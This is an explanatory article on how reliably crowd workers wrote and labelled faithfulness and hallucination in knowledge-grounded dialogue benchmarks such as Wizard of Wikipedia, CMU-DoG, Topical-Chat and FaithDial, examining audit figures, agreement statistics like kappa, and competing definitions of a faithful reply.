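# How reliable is crowdsourced annotation of faithfulness and hallucination in dialogue benchmarks?

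## What do crowd workers do in a grounded dialogue benchmark?

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, one speaker has a source text and should base replies on it. The source is usually a passage from Wikipedia, sometimes a single sentence. Researchers want chatbots that can do this so that people can ask about a topic and get answers traceable to a written source. They train and test these chatbots on benchmarks, which are collections of conversations that pair each reply with its source. Crowd workers, who take short paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, have done much of the writing and checking for these benchmarks. A benchmark's reliability depends on how closely they kept to the source when writing replies and how well they spotted departures from it when checking them.

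In one exchange from a benchmark called Wizard of Wikipedia, the source is a sentence that defines surfing as a water sport in which the rider travels on the forward or deep face of a moving wave. One speaker would love to learn but is terrified of sharks, and asks the other, "Do you surf?" The crowd worker who answered said they absolutely love surfing, called riding on the forward face of a moving wave exhilarating, and asked whether there were a lot of sharks nearby. The reply works well as conversation, but only the detail about the forward face of the wave comes from the source. The love of surfing comes from the worker, or from a character the worker was playing. In this field, a hallucination is any content in a reply that the source does not support. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a rewritten version of the benchmark, labels this reply a "partial hallucination".

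### Writers and judges

Crowd workers do two jobs in these benchmarks. Writers compose replies, which the benchmark treats as gold replies, the correct answers a model should learn to produce. Judges read a reply beside its source and label it as faithful or hallucinated.

Crowd workers wrote the dialogues in the three best-known collections. For Wizard of Wikipedia, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired a "wizard" with an "apprentice", a curious learner who saw no source. Before each reply, the wizard saw Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search system, clicked on the most relevant sentence (or on "no sentence used"), and typed a message. The collection contains 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns. The wizard could click on only one sentence per turn, although several articles were on the screen. If a wizard combined facts from two sentences, the record therefore shows the source of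 only one.

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) describes 4,112 conversations about 30 films, now known as CMU-DoG. Each film had a document in four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three with scenes from the plot, and a new section appeared as the chat went on. Only one worker could see the document in 2,128 of the conversations, and both could in the other 1,984. The third collection, *Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023, first published in 2019), has about 11,000 conversations between workers with no fixed roles. Both partners had reading sets drawn from newspaper articles, Wikipedia and fun facts from Reddit, and these were sometimes identical. After each message, the writer ticked the section it came from, with "Personal Knowledge" as one of the options.

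Judges usually came later and worked for other research teams. Some labelled the output of models, and others labelled the writers' gold replies. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited gold replies from all three collections in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. Their judges were two students with a background in linguistics and, for a larger sample from Wizard of Wikipedia, Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. The amount of reading depends on the collection, as the average source has 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and about 300 in Topical-Chat. For FaithDial, workers both judged and wrote, first labelling a reply and then rewriting it if it went beyond the source.

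Workers in either job can let a hallucination through. A writer may add a personal story, which becomes part of a gold reply, or a judge may overlook an unsupported detail and mark the reply as faithful. To measure the writers' failures, researchers sample gold replies and compare them with their sources. For the judges' failures, they re-annotate labeled replies more carefully and count how many labels change. The two measurements are not quite independent, because every audit of writers relies on judges. Lenient judges will undercount the writers' hallucinations, and overly strict judges will overcount them.

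### The labels

Most of the vocabulary comes from BEGIN, a benchmark of 8,113 model-generated replies for testing automatic measures of faithfulness. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*. They started from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (here, the source) entails another (the reply), contradicts it, or does neither. After reading 200 replies from a language model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, they split "neither" into three categories: hallucinated replies, which stay on topic but contain information the reader cannot verify from the source; off-topic replies; and generic replies, which are too vague to verify. The split mattered because models mostly added information rather than contradicting the source, which happened in only 0.6% of the replies in the development set.

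The 2022 audit's adapted version of this scheme adds a label for mixed replies and has no separate labels for contradictions and off-topic replies, which would count as hallucinations under the audit's definition. The examples below all come from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Label in the 2022 audit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (faithful) | The source supports all the information in the reply | The source describes dragons as legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures. Asked where dragons come from, the writer is not sure, but knows of them as legendary creatures in myths around the world |
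| Hallucination | The reader cannot verify the reply from the source | The source is about time-travel stories that hinge on changing history. The writer names a Harry Potter story as a favourite version of time travel |
| Partial hallucination | The source supports part of the reply only | The source defines love as a variety of emotional and mental states. The writer repeats this, after agreeing that people portray romance as impossible actions |
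| Generic | The reply conveys no factual information | The source defines hard rock. The writer asks, "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The source supports the reply, but the reply ignores the conversation | The source defines marketing. The other speaker cannot find a job and asks what the writer does. The writer recites the definition |

Judges on Mechanical Turk assigned these labels by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether the reply contained any information that the evidence did not support, such as facts, opinions or feelings. If they answered yes, they said what kind of information it was and whether the reply also contained something supported, which separates partial from full hallucination. If they answered no, they decided whether the reply was faithful or generic, and for a faithful reply, whether it cooperated with the other speaker.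 A single unsupported clause therefore keeps even a long, otherwise accurate reply out of the faithful class, while a reply marked uncooperative is still supported by the evidence.

These labels record whether the source supports a reply, not whether the reply is true. Dziri and colleagues count content as hallucinated when the source does not support it, "even if it is true in the real world". In one BEGIN example, the source gives Bob Ross's dates and describes him as an American painter, art instructor and television host. A reply that calls him an American painter and television host is faithful. If the reply had also said that his programme was called *The Joy of Painting*, that would be true but still a hallucination, because the source does not mention the title. BEGIN also treats opinions and personal experiences as hallucinations, so "I love to take walks in the park" is one even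 if the writer meant it sincerely. A reply that accurately repeats a mistake in the source is faithful.

### Two formal definitions

FaithDial has the most explicit logical definition. Let *K* be the set of statements in the source at a given turn and *u* the reply. Then *u* is faithful if and only if there is some non-empty subset Γ of *K* such that

Γ ⊨ *u*

where ⊨ stands for logical consequence: there is no interpretation on which every statement in Γ is true and *u* is false. The reply may rest on one statement or on several, but it cannot rest on none. (Extra premises never cancel a logical consequence, so a reply that follows from part of the source also follows from the whole of it.)

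Read literally, this definition is stricter than the way people use it. In the corrected version of the surfing turn, the speaker explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and only then describes what a surfer does. Nothing in a source about waves entails that the speaker is a bot. But FaithDial's workers had to acknowledge ignorance when the source could not answer the question, and a reply that does so can still be labelled "faithful". Questions don't fit the definition either, since "Have you ever watched people surf?" is neither true nor false and so cannot be entailed. In practice, people apply the definition to what the reply asserts about the topic.

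*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more intuitive test. Under its framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would agree, with some chosen level of confidence, to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". Replies in a conversation seldom make sense alone, so the framework first requires a paraphrase that does. Suppose a user has asked about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system answers that he was 25. The statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source with his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) passes, even though it doesn't state his age and the hearer has to calculate it.

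Rashkin and colleagues turned this into two questions for nine full-time annotators they had trained for the task. The annotators first read the conversation and the reply without the source, and decided whether they could understand all the information in the reply. They then saw the source and decided whether it fully supported that information. This order matters because readers who can already see the source tend to use it to make sense of a vague reply.

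The two definitions agree on easy cases but differ when a reply depends on background knowledge. For example, a source might give the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King*, and a reply might say that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reply follows from the source only if one also knows that these three films make up the trilogy, and strict logical consequence does not allow that knowledge to be assumed. Under AIS, whether the reply is attributable to the source depends on what one expects a generic hearer to know, and Rashkin and colleagues list this case among those where judges may reasonably disagree.

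### Agreement between judges

Faithfulness rarely has an answer key, so researchers have several judges label the same replies and report how much they agree. Artstein and Poesio's survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, explains that this practice assumes data are reliable if coders can be shown to agree on the categories.

The raw percentage of agreement is a poor guide, because judges who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

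κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of items on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each judge assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance for any number of judges, but it compares observed with expected disagreement and can be used with missing labels and graded scales.

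Correcting for chance agreement can turn high raw agreement into a kappa near zero. Suppose two judges read the same 100 replies and each marks 95 as faithful and 5 as hallucinated, but they never mark the same reply as hallucinated. They disagree on 10 replies and agree on 90, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both answer "faithful" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both answer "hallucinated" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If each judge had split the replies evenly between the two labels and they still agreed on 90, *p*ₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

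Almost the same thing happened in *BanTMedQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of medical questions from Bangladesh with answers by doctors. Two other doctors checked each answer and agreed on 90.4% of them, but kappa was −0.011 because 95% of all the ratings were approvals. The paper calls kappa uninformative in this situation and also reports Gwet's AC₁, another agreement coefficient, which was 0.894.

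*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) describes a dispute among statisticians over kappa. Gwet objects that kappa's formula estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as though the judges had assigned them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to achieve, by any measure, when the items are nearly all alike. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, adds a practical problem, which is that tiny changes in expected or observed agreement can change kappa greatly when the two are close.

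For hallucination labels, though, a kappa near zero is often informative. In the Bangladeshi data, both doctors rejected the same answer only 4 times in 2,000, compared with about 5 times expected by chance. They agreed that most answers were good but not on which ones were bad, and a benchmark meant to catch bad replies needs annotators to agree on which those are.

The effect also shows up in dialogue. When Rashkin and colleagues had judges rate replies to Wizard of Wikipedia prompts, pairs of judges agreed 93% of the time on whether a reply was understandable and 88% of the time on whether the source supported it. But alpha was lower for the first question (0.60) than for the second (0.79). Nearly all the replies were understandable, so judges needed little skill to agree on that question.

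A high kappa does not mean that the labels are correct. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, separates reliability, the consistency of an instrument, from validity, its correctness against a desired standard, and compares annotation to taking a temperature. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid. Judges who share a blind spot can likewise agree on wrong labels, and no agreement statistic will detect the error.

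Rashkin and colleagues compared their trained judges with an expert consensus on a set of conversational question-answering replies. Pairs of judges agreed on whether the source supported a reply 89% of the time (alpha 0.76), but individual judges agreed with the experts only 78% of the time (alpha 0.54). Most of the disagreements had a common cause, as in one case where the reply named John Mayer but the name appeared in the document mostly as just "mayer". The judges assumed that this was the same man and accepted the reply, while the experts did not. The experts were two of the paper's authors, they covered only 50 examples from this set, and they accepted either answer in some ambiguous cases. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the judges were lenient in the same way than of how many labels were wrong.

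## How many human-written replies go beyond their source?

In each of the three best-known benchmarks, more than half of the human-written replies go beyond their source. The main evidence is a 2022 audit by Dziri and colleagues, who checked how closely the human writers had kept to their sources to find out whether chatbots hallucinate because of their training data or because of the models themselves. They knew of no earlier audit of conversational benchmarks.

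The researchers drew 200 replies at random from the training portion of each benchmark and gave them to the two linguistics students, who had trained by discussing the task at length with the researchers and writing justifications for their ratings of 50 examples. For Wizard of Wikipedia, the researchers sampled only from the 82,722 training replies whose writers had selected a source sentence, so the results for that benchmark don't cover replies written without one.

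The students' labels gave these shares, in per cent:

| Label | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hallucination | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Partial hallucination | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Full and partial together | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| Faithful | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Uncooperative (supported, but ignores the conversation) | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

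Because the samples are small, each total is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The usual formula for a 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of 55% to 69% for Wizard of Wikipedia, where *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 200. The ranges for CMU-DoG (60% to 73%) and Topical-Chat (57% to 71%) overlap with it, so the totals don't show that any benchmark is worse than the others. They also don't quite establish the audit's headline claim that the share is more than 60% in all three, though there is little doubt that it is more than half.

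The sample sizes are also approximate. If each sample had exactly 200 replies with one label each, every share would be a multiple of 0.5%, and most are not. The CMU-DoG shares fit a sample of 197 and the Topical-Chat shares fit a sample of 205, which hardly changes the ranges. What the Topical-Chat sample represents is less clear, because Dziri and colleagues list 292,215 grounded replies in the Topical-Chat training set, while Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, who built the dataset, count only 198,306 messages in total in that training set.

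### What the writers added

The totals are similar, but the writers used very different amounts of the source. In Wizard of Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the hallucinated replies also contain something from the source, whereas in CMU-DoG fewer than one in ten do. Partly hallucinated, faithful and uncooperative replies, which all convey at least something from the source, together make up 75% of replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, 41% in Topical-Chat and 25% in CMU-DoG. The higher share in Wizard of Wikipedia was one reason Dziri and colleagues later chose it as the raw material for FaithDial, since partly hallucinated replies can be repaired but fully hallucinated ones have to be thrown out.

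The audit's own examples of hallucinated replies come from all three benchmarks:

- In Wizard of Wikipedia, the source says that science fiction often explores the consequences of scientific innovation. The writer picks up the idea of negative consequences, but uses it to recommend the television series *Fringe*, which the source does not mention, and calls it "incredibly well written".
- In CMU-DoG, the source is a passage from the plot of *The Social Network*, up to the point where the Winklevoss twins and their business partner invite Mark Zuckerberg to work on a dating site. The writer mentions the lawsuits that followed and says that Justin Timberlake is in the film, adding, "I don't think I've ever seen him act."
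- In Topical-Chat, the source is an encyclopedia paragraph about Google with some fun facts, one of them about the goats that mow its lawns. The writer says that Google's services are good but that the company is too intrusive.

The person who wrote the Timberlake reply may have been less careless than it seems. CMU-DoG split each film's document into several sections, and the writer could have read about the cast in an earlier one. But the students checked each reply only against the source attached to that turn.

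Generic replies are more than twice as common in CMU-DoG and Topical-Chat as in Wizard of Wikipedia. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the BEGIN paper, gives the argument for putting them in their own class. It argues that acknowledgements and admissions of ignorance are basic elements of natural conversation, and that a measure of faithfulness should not penalise them as heavily as a misleading claim. Since generic replies contain nothing to check, they can also be left out of the count. The hallucinated share then rises to about 65% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 73% in Topical-Chat and 77% in CMU-DoG.

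To see what kind of content the writers had added, the students also labelled what each reply did in the conversation. They used Verbal Response Modes, a linguistic scheme that the audit reduced to six speech acts. "Disclosure" reveals the speaker's opinions, feelings or experiences, and "edification" gives information that is in principle objective. The other four are advice, questions, bare acknowledgements ("Yeah"), and "confirmation", in which speakers compare their own view or experience with the other person's.

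Most hallucinations were disclosures: 50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Edification was also common among them, so writers added outside facts, true or false, as well as talking about themselves. More than 70% of the faithful replies contained edification.

Dinan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had already noted in 2018 that the speakers in Wizard of Wikipedia gave each other "a mixture of facts and personal feelings". The audit added an estimate of how often this happened. Whether an opinion or a personal story should count as a hallucination is disputed. Such disclosures make up more than half of the hallucinations, so the answer greatly affects the totals.

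### Why did the crowd find more?

Dziri and colleagues worried that 200 replies were too few to support conclusions about a whole dataset, so they had four trained crowd workers label another 4,000 training replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. They chose that dataset because its short sources made the work faster. The workers marked 74.4% of the replies as hallucinated, 12 points more than the students had. Dziri and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the result holds on a larger scale. It does confirm that hallucination is common, but the 12-point gap needs an explanation.

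Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The crowd's figure is well above the students' range of 55% to 69% and is precise to within about 1.4 points. If both groups had applied the same standard to random samples from the same pool, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

Random carelessness by the crowd doesn't explain it either. Suppose that 62% of the replies really are hallucinated and that workers are equally likely to misjudge a hallucinated reply and an acceptable one. They would then miss more hallucinated replies than they wrongly flagged acceptable ones, and the share they flagged would fall towards 50%. To reach 74.4%, the crowd must have flagged at least a third of the replies that the students would have passed.

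One overly strict worker could not have produced this result. If the four workers shared the work equally, and three flagged replies at the students' rate while the fourth flagged every reply, they would have flagged only 71.5% overall. At least two of the workers must have been stricter than the students, and quite possibly all four were.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups applied different standards for what counts as unsupported. The crowd workers' instructions may have encouraged strictness, because a note below the first question, on unsupported content, warned that a reply on the right topic might still contain extra information. In the example on the workers' screen, one speaker has been a vegetarian since 1983, and the source lists common motives for vegetarianism. The reply begins "That's great!" and then asks which of these motives applied. A strict judge could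 call "That's great!" an unsupported opinion, while a lenient one would regard it as politeness.

It is harder to say which group was right. The students agreed with each other more closely than the crowd workers did (kappa of 0.89 against 0.75), but they could still have been too lenient. To test this directly, both groups would have to label the same replies and then settle the disagreements one by one, and the audit reports no such comparison. The usual worry is that crowd workers miss hallucinations, but here they flagged more than the students, who had linguistic training.

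### The larger count in FaithDial

The workers who rewrote Wizard of Wikipedia for FaithDial first labeled the original replies using the audit's scheme. Dziri and colleagues report that in this much larger count, 71.4% of the original replies were hallucinated, 20.9% were faithful, and 7.7% were generic or uncooperative.

The FaithDial paper calls this an audit of "the entirety of WoW", but its description of the data shows that the audit covered about a quarter of the dialogues. The researchers removed conversations in which the writers had relied on personal knowledge instead of a source sentence, and kept only those that the information-seeking speaker had opened. They used all the remaining conversations in the validation and test sets, but could afford only 44% of those in the training set. That left 5,649 of the 22,311 dialogues, with roughly 25,000 replies by the knowledgeable speaker.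 The sample includes 22% of the original training dialogues and about 40% of those for validation and testing.

Sampling error is negligible with so many replies, but the selection of conversations could bias the result. Dropping the conversations without a source probably lowered the count, since those writers had nothing to be faithful to. The effect of keeping only conversations that the seeker opened is harder to guess. A seeker who speaks first may ask about something the source doesn't cover, as in the surfing exchange, where the first question was whether the other speaker surfed. The 71.4% is a good estimate for the dialogues in FaithDial but a less certain one for all of Wizard of Wikipedia.

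FaithDial's 71.4% is close to the 74.4% from the audit's crowd workers, but the two counts are not independent. All five people who wrote the audit also worked on the FaithDial paper, with two others. Both sets of workers answered nearly the same questions after similar training. Both papers also report the same agreement figures for 500 replies (0.75 for the labels and 0.61 for the speech acts), so they may share some annotations. The match shows that trained crowd workers get similar results with these instructions, but another team with its own instructions might get different results.

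The labelling task may have biased FaithDial's count downward. Workers had to rewrite replies they labelled as hallucinated but could leave alone those they labelled as faithful and cooperative, so anyone trying to save effort would have flagged too few hallucinations.

FaithDial's figure is higher still, with 84.7% of replies edited, but it is not a hallucination rate because workers also had to enrich generic replies and fix uncooperative ones. Some edits must have had other reasons, since only 79.1% of the replies were labelled as something other than faithful.

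### Ratings by a different team

Rashkin and colleagues provide a more independent check. They tested their AIS framework on human-written replies from Wizard of Wikipedia as well as model output. Five trained annotators rated each reply, and the majority decided. They set aside 4% of the 200 human-written replies as unfit to rate and found the rest understandable, but judged only 15.6% of the rest (about 30 of 192) fully attributable to the source. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 21%.

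The nearest equivalent in the students' results is the combined share of faithful and uncooperative replies, 32.7%, because AIS annotators were told to ignore whether a reply was relevant. The AIS figure is about half that. AIS has no separate class for generic replies, but this cannot explain the difference, because the supported share in the students' sample would still be 32.7% if every generic reply had failed the AIS test.

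The choice of replies may account for some of it. Rashkin and colleagues used test conversations on topics that also appear in the training set, and only replies to messages containing a question mark. They wanted to avoid chit-chat, but people in these conversations often ask personal questions. In one example, a speaker who was born and raised in Kentucky asks whether the other has ever been there. The only information in the source is that Kentucky is a state in the east south-central region of the United States. The writer answers that their parents are from Kentucky and that they have visited a few times, and works in the phrase about the region. The 15.6% therefore covers only replies to questions, and the rate across all replies could be higher.

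The annotators were also strict, as their instructions told them to reject a reply that changed even slight details. Even so, when they rated human-written reference texts from three other datasets in the same way, they found that the source fully supported 87.8% of the answers in QReCC, a set of conversational questions and answers, and 91.0% of the table descriptions in ToTTo. For news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the share was 54.1%. The failures in these datasets were often small. For example, one news summary stated that Blackpool were bottom of their football league, and one QReCC answer gave the year of the musical *Carousel*, but neither detail was in the source.

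The low score for Wizard of Wikipedia thus reflects its replies more than the annotators. Rashkin and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators wanted conversations to be engaging as well as informative, and that the writers could use the documents at their discretion.

### Newer work

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had earlier asked two people to rate how effectively each of 150 human replies in Topical-Chat used a sentence from the reading material, on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.92. The researchers had picked the sentence whose wording was most similar to the reply, which favoured higher scores. The score cannot be converted into a hallucination rate, because a reply can make full use of a sentence and then add an unsupported anecdote.

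Language models now do much of this rating, and some of their instructions have the same limitation. In a prompt for Topical-Chat reproduced in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), the model must decide whether a reply "uses" the given fact. The *Fringe* recommendation would have a fair chance of passing that test.

*Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) comes closer to a faithfulness count. It uses a judge based on the language model Claude to label model-written replies on FaithDial as faithful or hallucinated. The judge's prompt includes the human reply only as a reference, so the human reply is not labeled. The judge's standard is also looser than the audit's, because a reply may draw on earlier turns of the conversation as well as on the source.

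Researchers still use the original replies as the standard of correctness. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates models on Wizard of Wikipedia and calls its human replies the "ground-truth responses". It also evaluates them on FaithDial, which it describes as a version of that dataset with the hallucinated and subjective content edited out. The counts from 2021 and 2022 remain the main evidence on how many of the original replies the source supports.

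## How far does the count depend on the definition?

The audits count a reply as hallucinated even when the writer added only an opinion or a personal story. Many people would not call that an error. Someone who says they love surfing has not made a false claim about surfing, and a conversation partner who never expressed a view would be dull. The other speaker often asked for the opinion or story. A linguist examined 400 replies from FaithDial and found that half of the replies that had to admit ignorance followed a personal question or a request for an opinion.

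Dziri and colleagues concede part of this objection in their audit. They call sharing thoughts, opinions and feelings "natural in conversations", but add that the writers who did so often ignored the source.

Their main answer, in the FaithDial paper, is that a chatbot trained on people's replies can learn to make claims that are false for a chatbot, such as being a nurse, even though they may well be true of the person who wrote them. Dziri and colleagues give an example from a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. When the other speaker asked whether it had considered being a paramedic, it generated "I'm a nurse", followed by a remark about how tiring the hospital can be. A model trained on the rewritten replies generated a reply that it was a bot and couldn't be a paramedic, followed by a description of the job.

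This is a good argument about what the replies should be used for, but it does not show that the writers did anything wrong. FaithDial defines the knowledgeable speaker as a bot that may use only the source, while the human seeker may say almost anything. The original writers were people, and nobody had asked them to write as bots. On this reading, the audit's 62% is the share of Wizard of Wikipedia replies that would be bad examples for such a bot to learn from.

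The argument also works better for experiences than for opinions. "I'm a nurse" is false when any chatbot says it. Dziri and colleagues mark a model reply containing "Green is so nice to have" as a partial hallucination, but it is less clear what is false about that opinion. They mark another model's reply on the same topic as faithful, although it opens with "Oh, cool!" They also accept opinions that the source supports, and about 13% of the faithful replies in FaithDial consist of disclosure alone.

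### One reply under several definitions

How the surfing reply from Wizard of Wikipedia is classified depends on the scheme. Under the audit's scheme, it is a partial hallucination because only the detail about the wave comes from the source.

The reply fails under AIS because nobody would agree that, according to an encyclopedia sentence about waves, the speaker loves to surf. Rashkin and colleagues had judges rate whole replies, reasoning that one unsupported span is enough to fail the whole reply, so this reply gets the same verdict as one that ignores the source completely. The question about sharks at the end doesn't affect the result. The formal definition of AIS covers only statements, and Rashkin and colleagues leave questions to future work, suggesting that judges might skip them or check what they presuppose.

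A third scheme would probably let the reply through. In *Rome was built in 1776*, Santhanam, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) set out to label chatbot output without penalising small talk. Their judges first saw only the conversation and the reply, and rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate the reply was and how much it needed verifying. If it scored at least 3 on both scales, the judges then saw the source and rated the reply's accuracy against it as incorrect, partly correct or completely correct. They also marked whether the reply made up information beyond the source and the conversation.

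Replies that are left out because they need no verification form a "non-verifiable" class, which includes opinions, suggestions, changes of topic, yes-or-no questions and personal information. A judge might put the surfing reply there, or might decide that the detail about the wave needs checking. In the second case, the reply would probably be labelled consistent with the source, because Santhanam and colleagues give that label to two example replies that state a preference. One is "Rafael Nadal is my favorite of the Big Four", where the source lists the four tennis players known by that name. The other declares a love of pecan pie and then repeats the source's information about serving it.

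Santhanam and colleagues also treat the conversation as a source of information, which the audit does not. The audit's form for crowd workers lists "acknowledging with information from the human" as a type of unsupported content. In the audit's own example of partial hallucination, the reply about love and romance, the writer took the remark about impossible actions from the other speaker's message, so they would not count that remark as made up.

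The leniency leaves some invented claims uncounted. One example of non-verifiable personal information is the reply "I live in the Arctic region" to a question about cold winters. From a chatbot, this is the kind of invented persona that worries the FaithDial team, but the first stage removes it before anyone checks for hallucination.

The non-verifiable class was large. In the first round, Santhanam and colleagues generated 3,600 replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations with versions of the language model GPT-2. Crowd workers judged 2,781 of them appropriate but only 1,869 of those worth verifying, so 33% of the appropriate replies were non-verifiable. In the second round, three in-house annotators kept 584 of 1,000 replies. Santhanam and colleagues call the other 41.6% non-verifiable, but the first annotation stage also screens out inappropriate replies, so some may have been removed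 for that reason. The first round removed 48% of replies for one reason or the other.

These are model replies, so the percentages don't apply directly to human writers, but they can be compared with the audit's results. The audit's judges also labelled replies from a GPT-2 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and found hallucinations in 81.2% of them. In the second round of the other study, 82 of the 584 remaining replies, or 14%, counted as inconsistent with the source. The models had different settings, and a partly correct reply could still count as consistent, but much of a gap this wide must come from the definitions.

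Santhanam and colleagues also trusted the human replies far more. To train an automatic detector of inconsistent replies, they used 68,957 replies by Wizard of Wikipedia writers as examples of consistent ones, assuming that the writers had kept to their sources. The detector caught only 4.6% of the inconsistent replies from the second round. This may be because the inconsistent examples in its training data were artificial, such as sentences with a "not" inserted. But a detector trained to accept "I love to surf" is also unlikely to learn to reject similar additions.

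### What remains without the opinions

A rough calculation shows how far the audit's total would fall if personal content were acceptable. Disclosure accounts for 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia. Excusing all of it leaves

62.0% × (1 − 0.509) ≈ 30%

of replies hallucinated, with a 95% range of about 24% to 37% from sampling error alone. The same calculation gives 29% for CMU-DoG and 25% for Topical-Chat. If the larger crowd sample from Wizard of Wikipedia had the same mix of speech acts, its 74.4% would fall to about 37%.

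The calculation assumes that the 50.9% covers both partial and full hallucinations. Dziri and colleagues give the figure for "hallucinations" without specifying which kind, but their chart breaks down the speech acts separately for each. If the figure covered only full hallucinations, not counting those disclosures as hallucinations would remove about 10 points and leave 52%, before allowing for opinions in partial hallucinations.

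The 30% figure is also right only if replies labelled as disclosure contain nothing else that the source fails to support, which is not always true. According to the second source sentence in the surfing conversation, good waves occur mainly in the ocean, but also in lakes and rivers. The writer mentions a hidden cove nearby and adds that such waves are "primarily found in the Pacific ocean". FaithDial's workers labelled this reply as both disclosure and edification. The cove can be excused as a personal detail, but the source does not support the factual claim about the Pacific. To the extent that hallucinated replies mix personal details with unsupported factual claims, 30% is too low.

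Other replies shift the estimate in the opposite direction. The remaining half of the hallucinations include advice, agreement and questions as well as stray facts. Someone who accepts a personal story would probably also accept a recommendation to watch *Fringe*, or agreement with what the other speaker has just said about romance. The audit doesn't give enough detail to tell which effect is larger, so the actual share could be above or below 30%.

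How excused opinions are counted makes a smaller difference. The calculation keeps every excused reply in the total and treats it as acceptable. Santhanam and colleagues would instead drop purely personal replies and keep those that also use the source. If disclosure is equally common among full and partial hallucinations, their approach raises the share of Wizard of Wikipedia replies still counted as hallucinated from 30% to about 34%, so most replies no longer count as hallucinated under either method.

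### Facts from other sentences

Some of the remaining hallucinations may be facts from other text the writer was reading. The audit's judges checked each reply only against the one sentence the writer had selected, so a fact from another sentence on the screen would look invented. If several sentences suited the reply, the writer's choice among them was partly arbitrary.

*Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue* (Eric, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people agree on the right sentence. Forty in-house annotators read 20 conversations from the benchmark, each with about 30 candidate sentences, and were asked to select every sentence that could be used in the next reply. Of the 610 candidates, only 7 were selected by all 40 annotators, and 177 were selected by none. Fleiss' kappa was 0.477 over all the candidates, but only 0.06 over the 20 sentences that the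 original writers had chosen.

The second figure, a kappa of 0.06, makes agreement look lower than it was. On average, 77% of the annotators accepted an original writer's sentence. Two people who said yes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²), and that kappa corresponds to agreement of about 67%. The annotators mostly approved of the writers' choices but disagreed about which ones were poor. Random groups of ten did not agree much better over the full set of candidates, with kappas between 0.40 and 0.59, so a few careless annotators did not cause the disagreement.

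In one of the paper's examples, a speaker asks whether the other knows any famous guitar players. The writer selected a sentence about Eric Clapton, but sentences about Buddy Guy, Doyle Bramhall II and John Mayall would have worked equally well. If the writer had also mentioned that Buddy Guy is a blues guitarist, the audit's standard would have counted that fact as unsupported, even though the sentence about Guy was on the screen.

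Eric and colleagues then had crowd workers repeat the task for one turn in each of 798 conversations, with ten workers per conversation. They counted a sentence as relevant if it got at least 60% of the votes. By this standard, 718 turns had more than one relevant sentence, 41 had exactly one and 39 had none. The average was 8 relevant sentences per turn, but this is partly a result of the method. They set the threshold at the point separating the top quarter of candidates from the rest, and a quarter of 30 candidates is 7.5.

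Among the 697 conversations where the original sentence, the one the writer chose, was a candidate, it fell short of the threshold in 160, or 23%. In 136 of those, at least one other candidate met it. For example, one speaker mentions having had their heart broken a few times and asks, "how about you?" The original sentence is about a couple in a television comedy who revive their alter egos before Valentine's Day, while other candidates describe the emotional pain of a broken heart.

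None of this shows how many of the audit's labels would change. Eric and colleagues asked which sentences could support a reply, not which ones the writer actually used. To count the labels that would change, judges would have to check the hallucinated replies against everything on the writer's screen. Only factual claims could be relabeled as supported, since no Wikipedia sentence supports a writer's claim to love surfing. The relabeled replies would therefore come mostly from the 30% that remains after excusing opinions, and could reduce that figure further.

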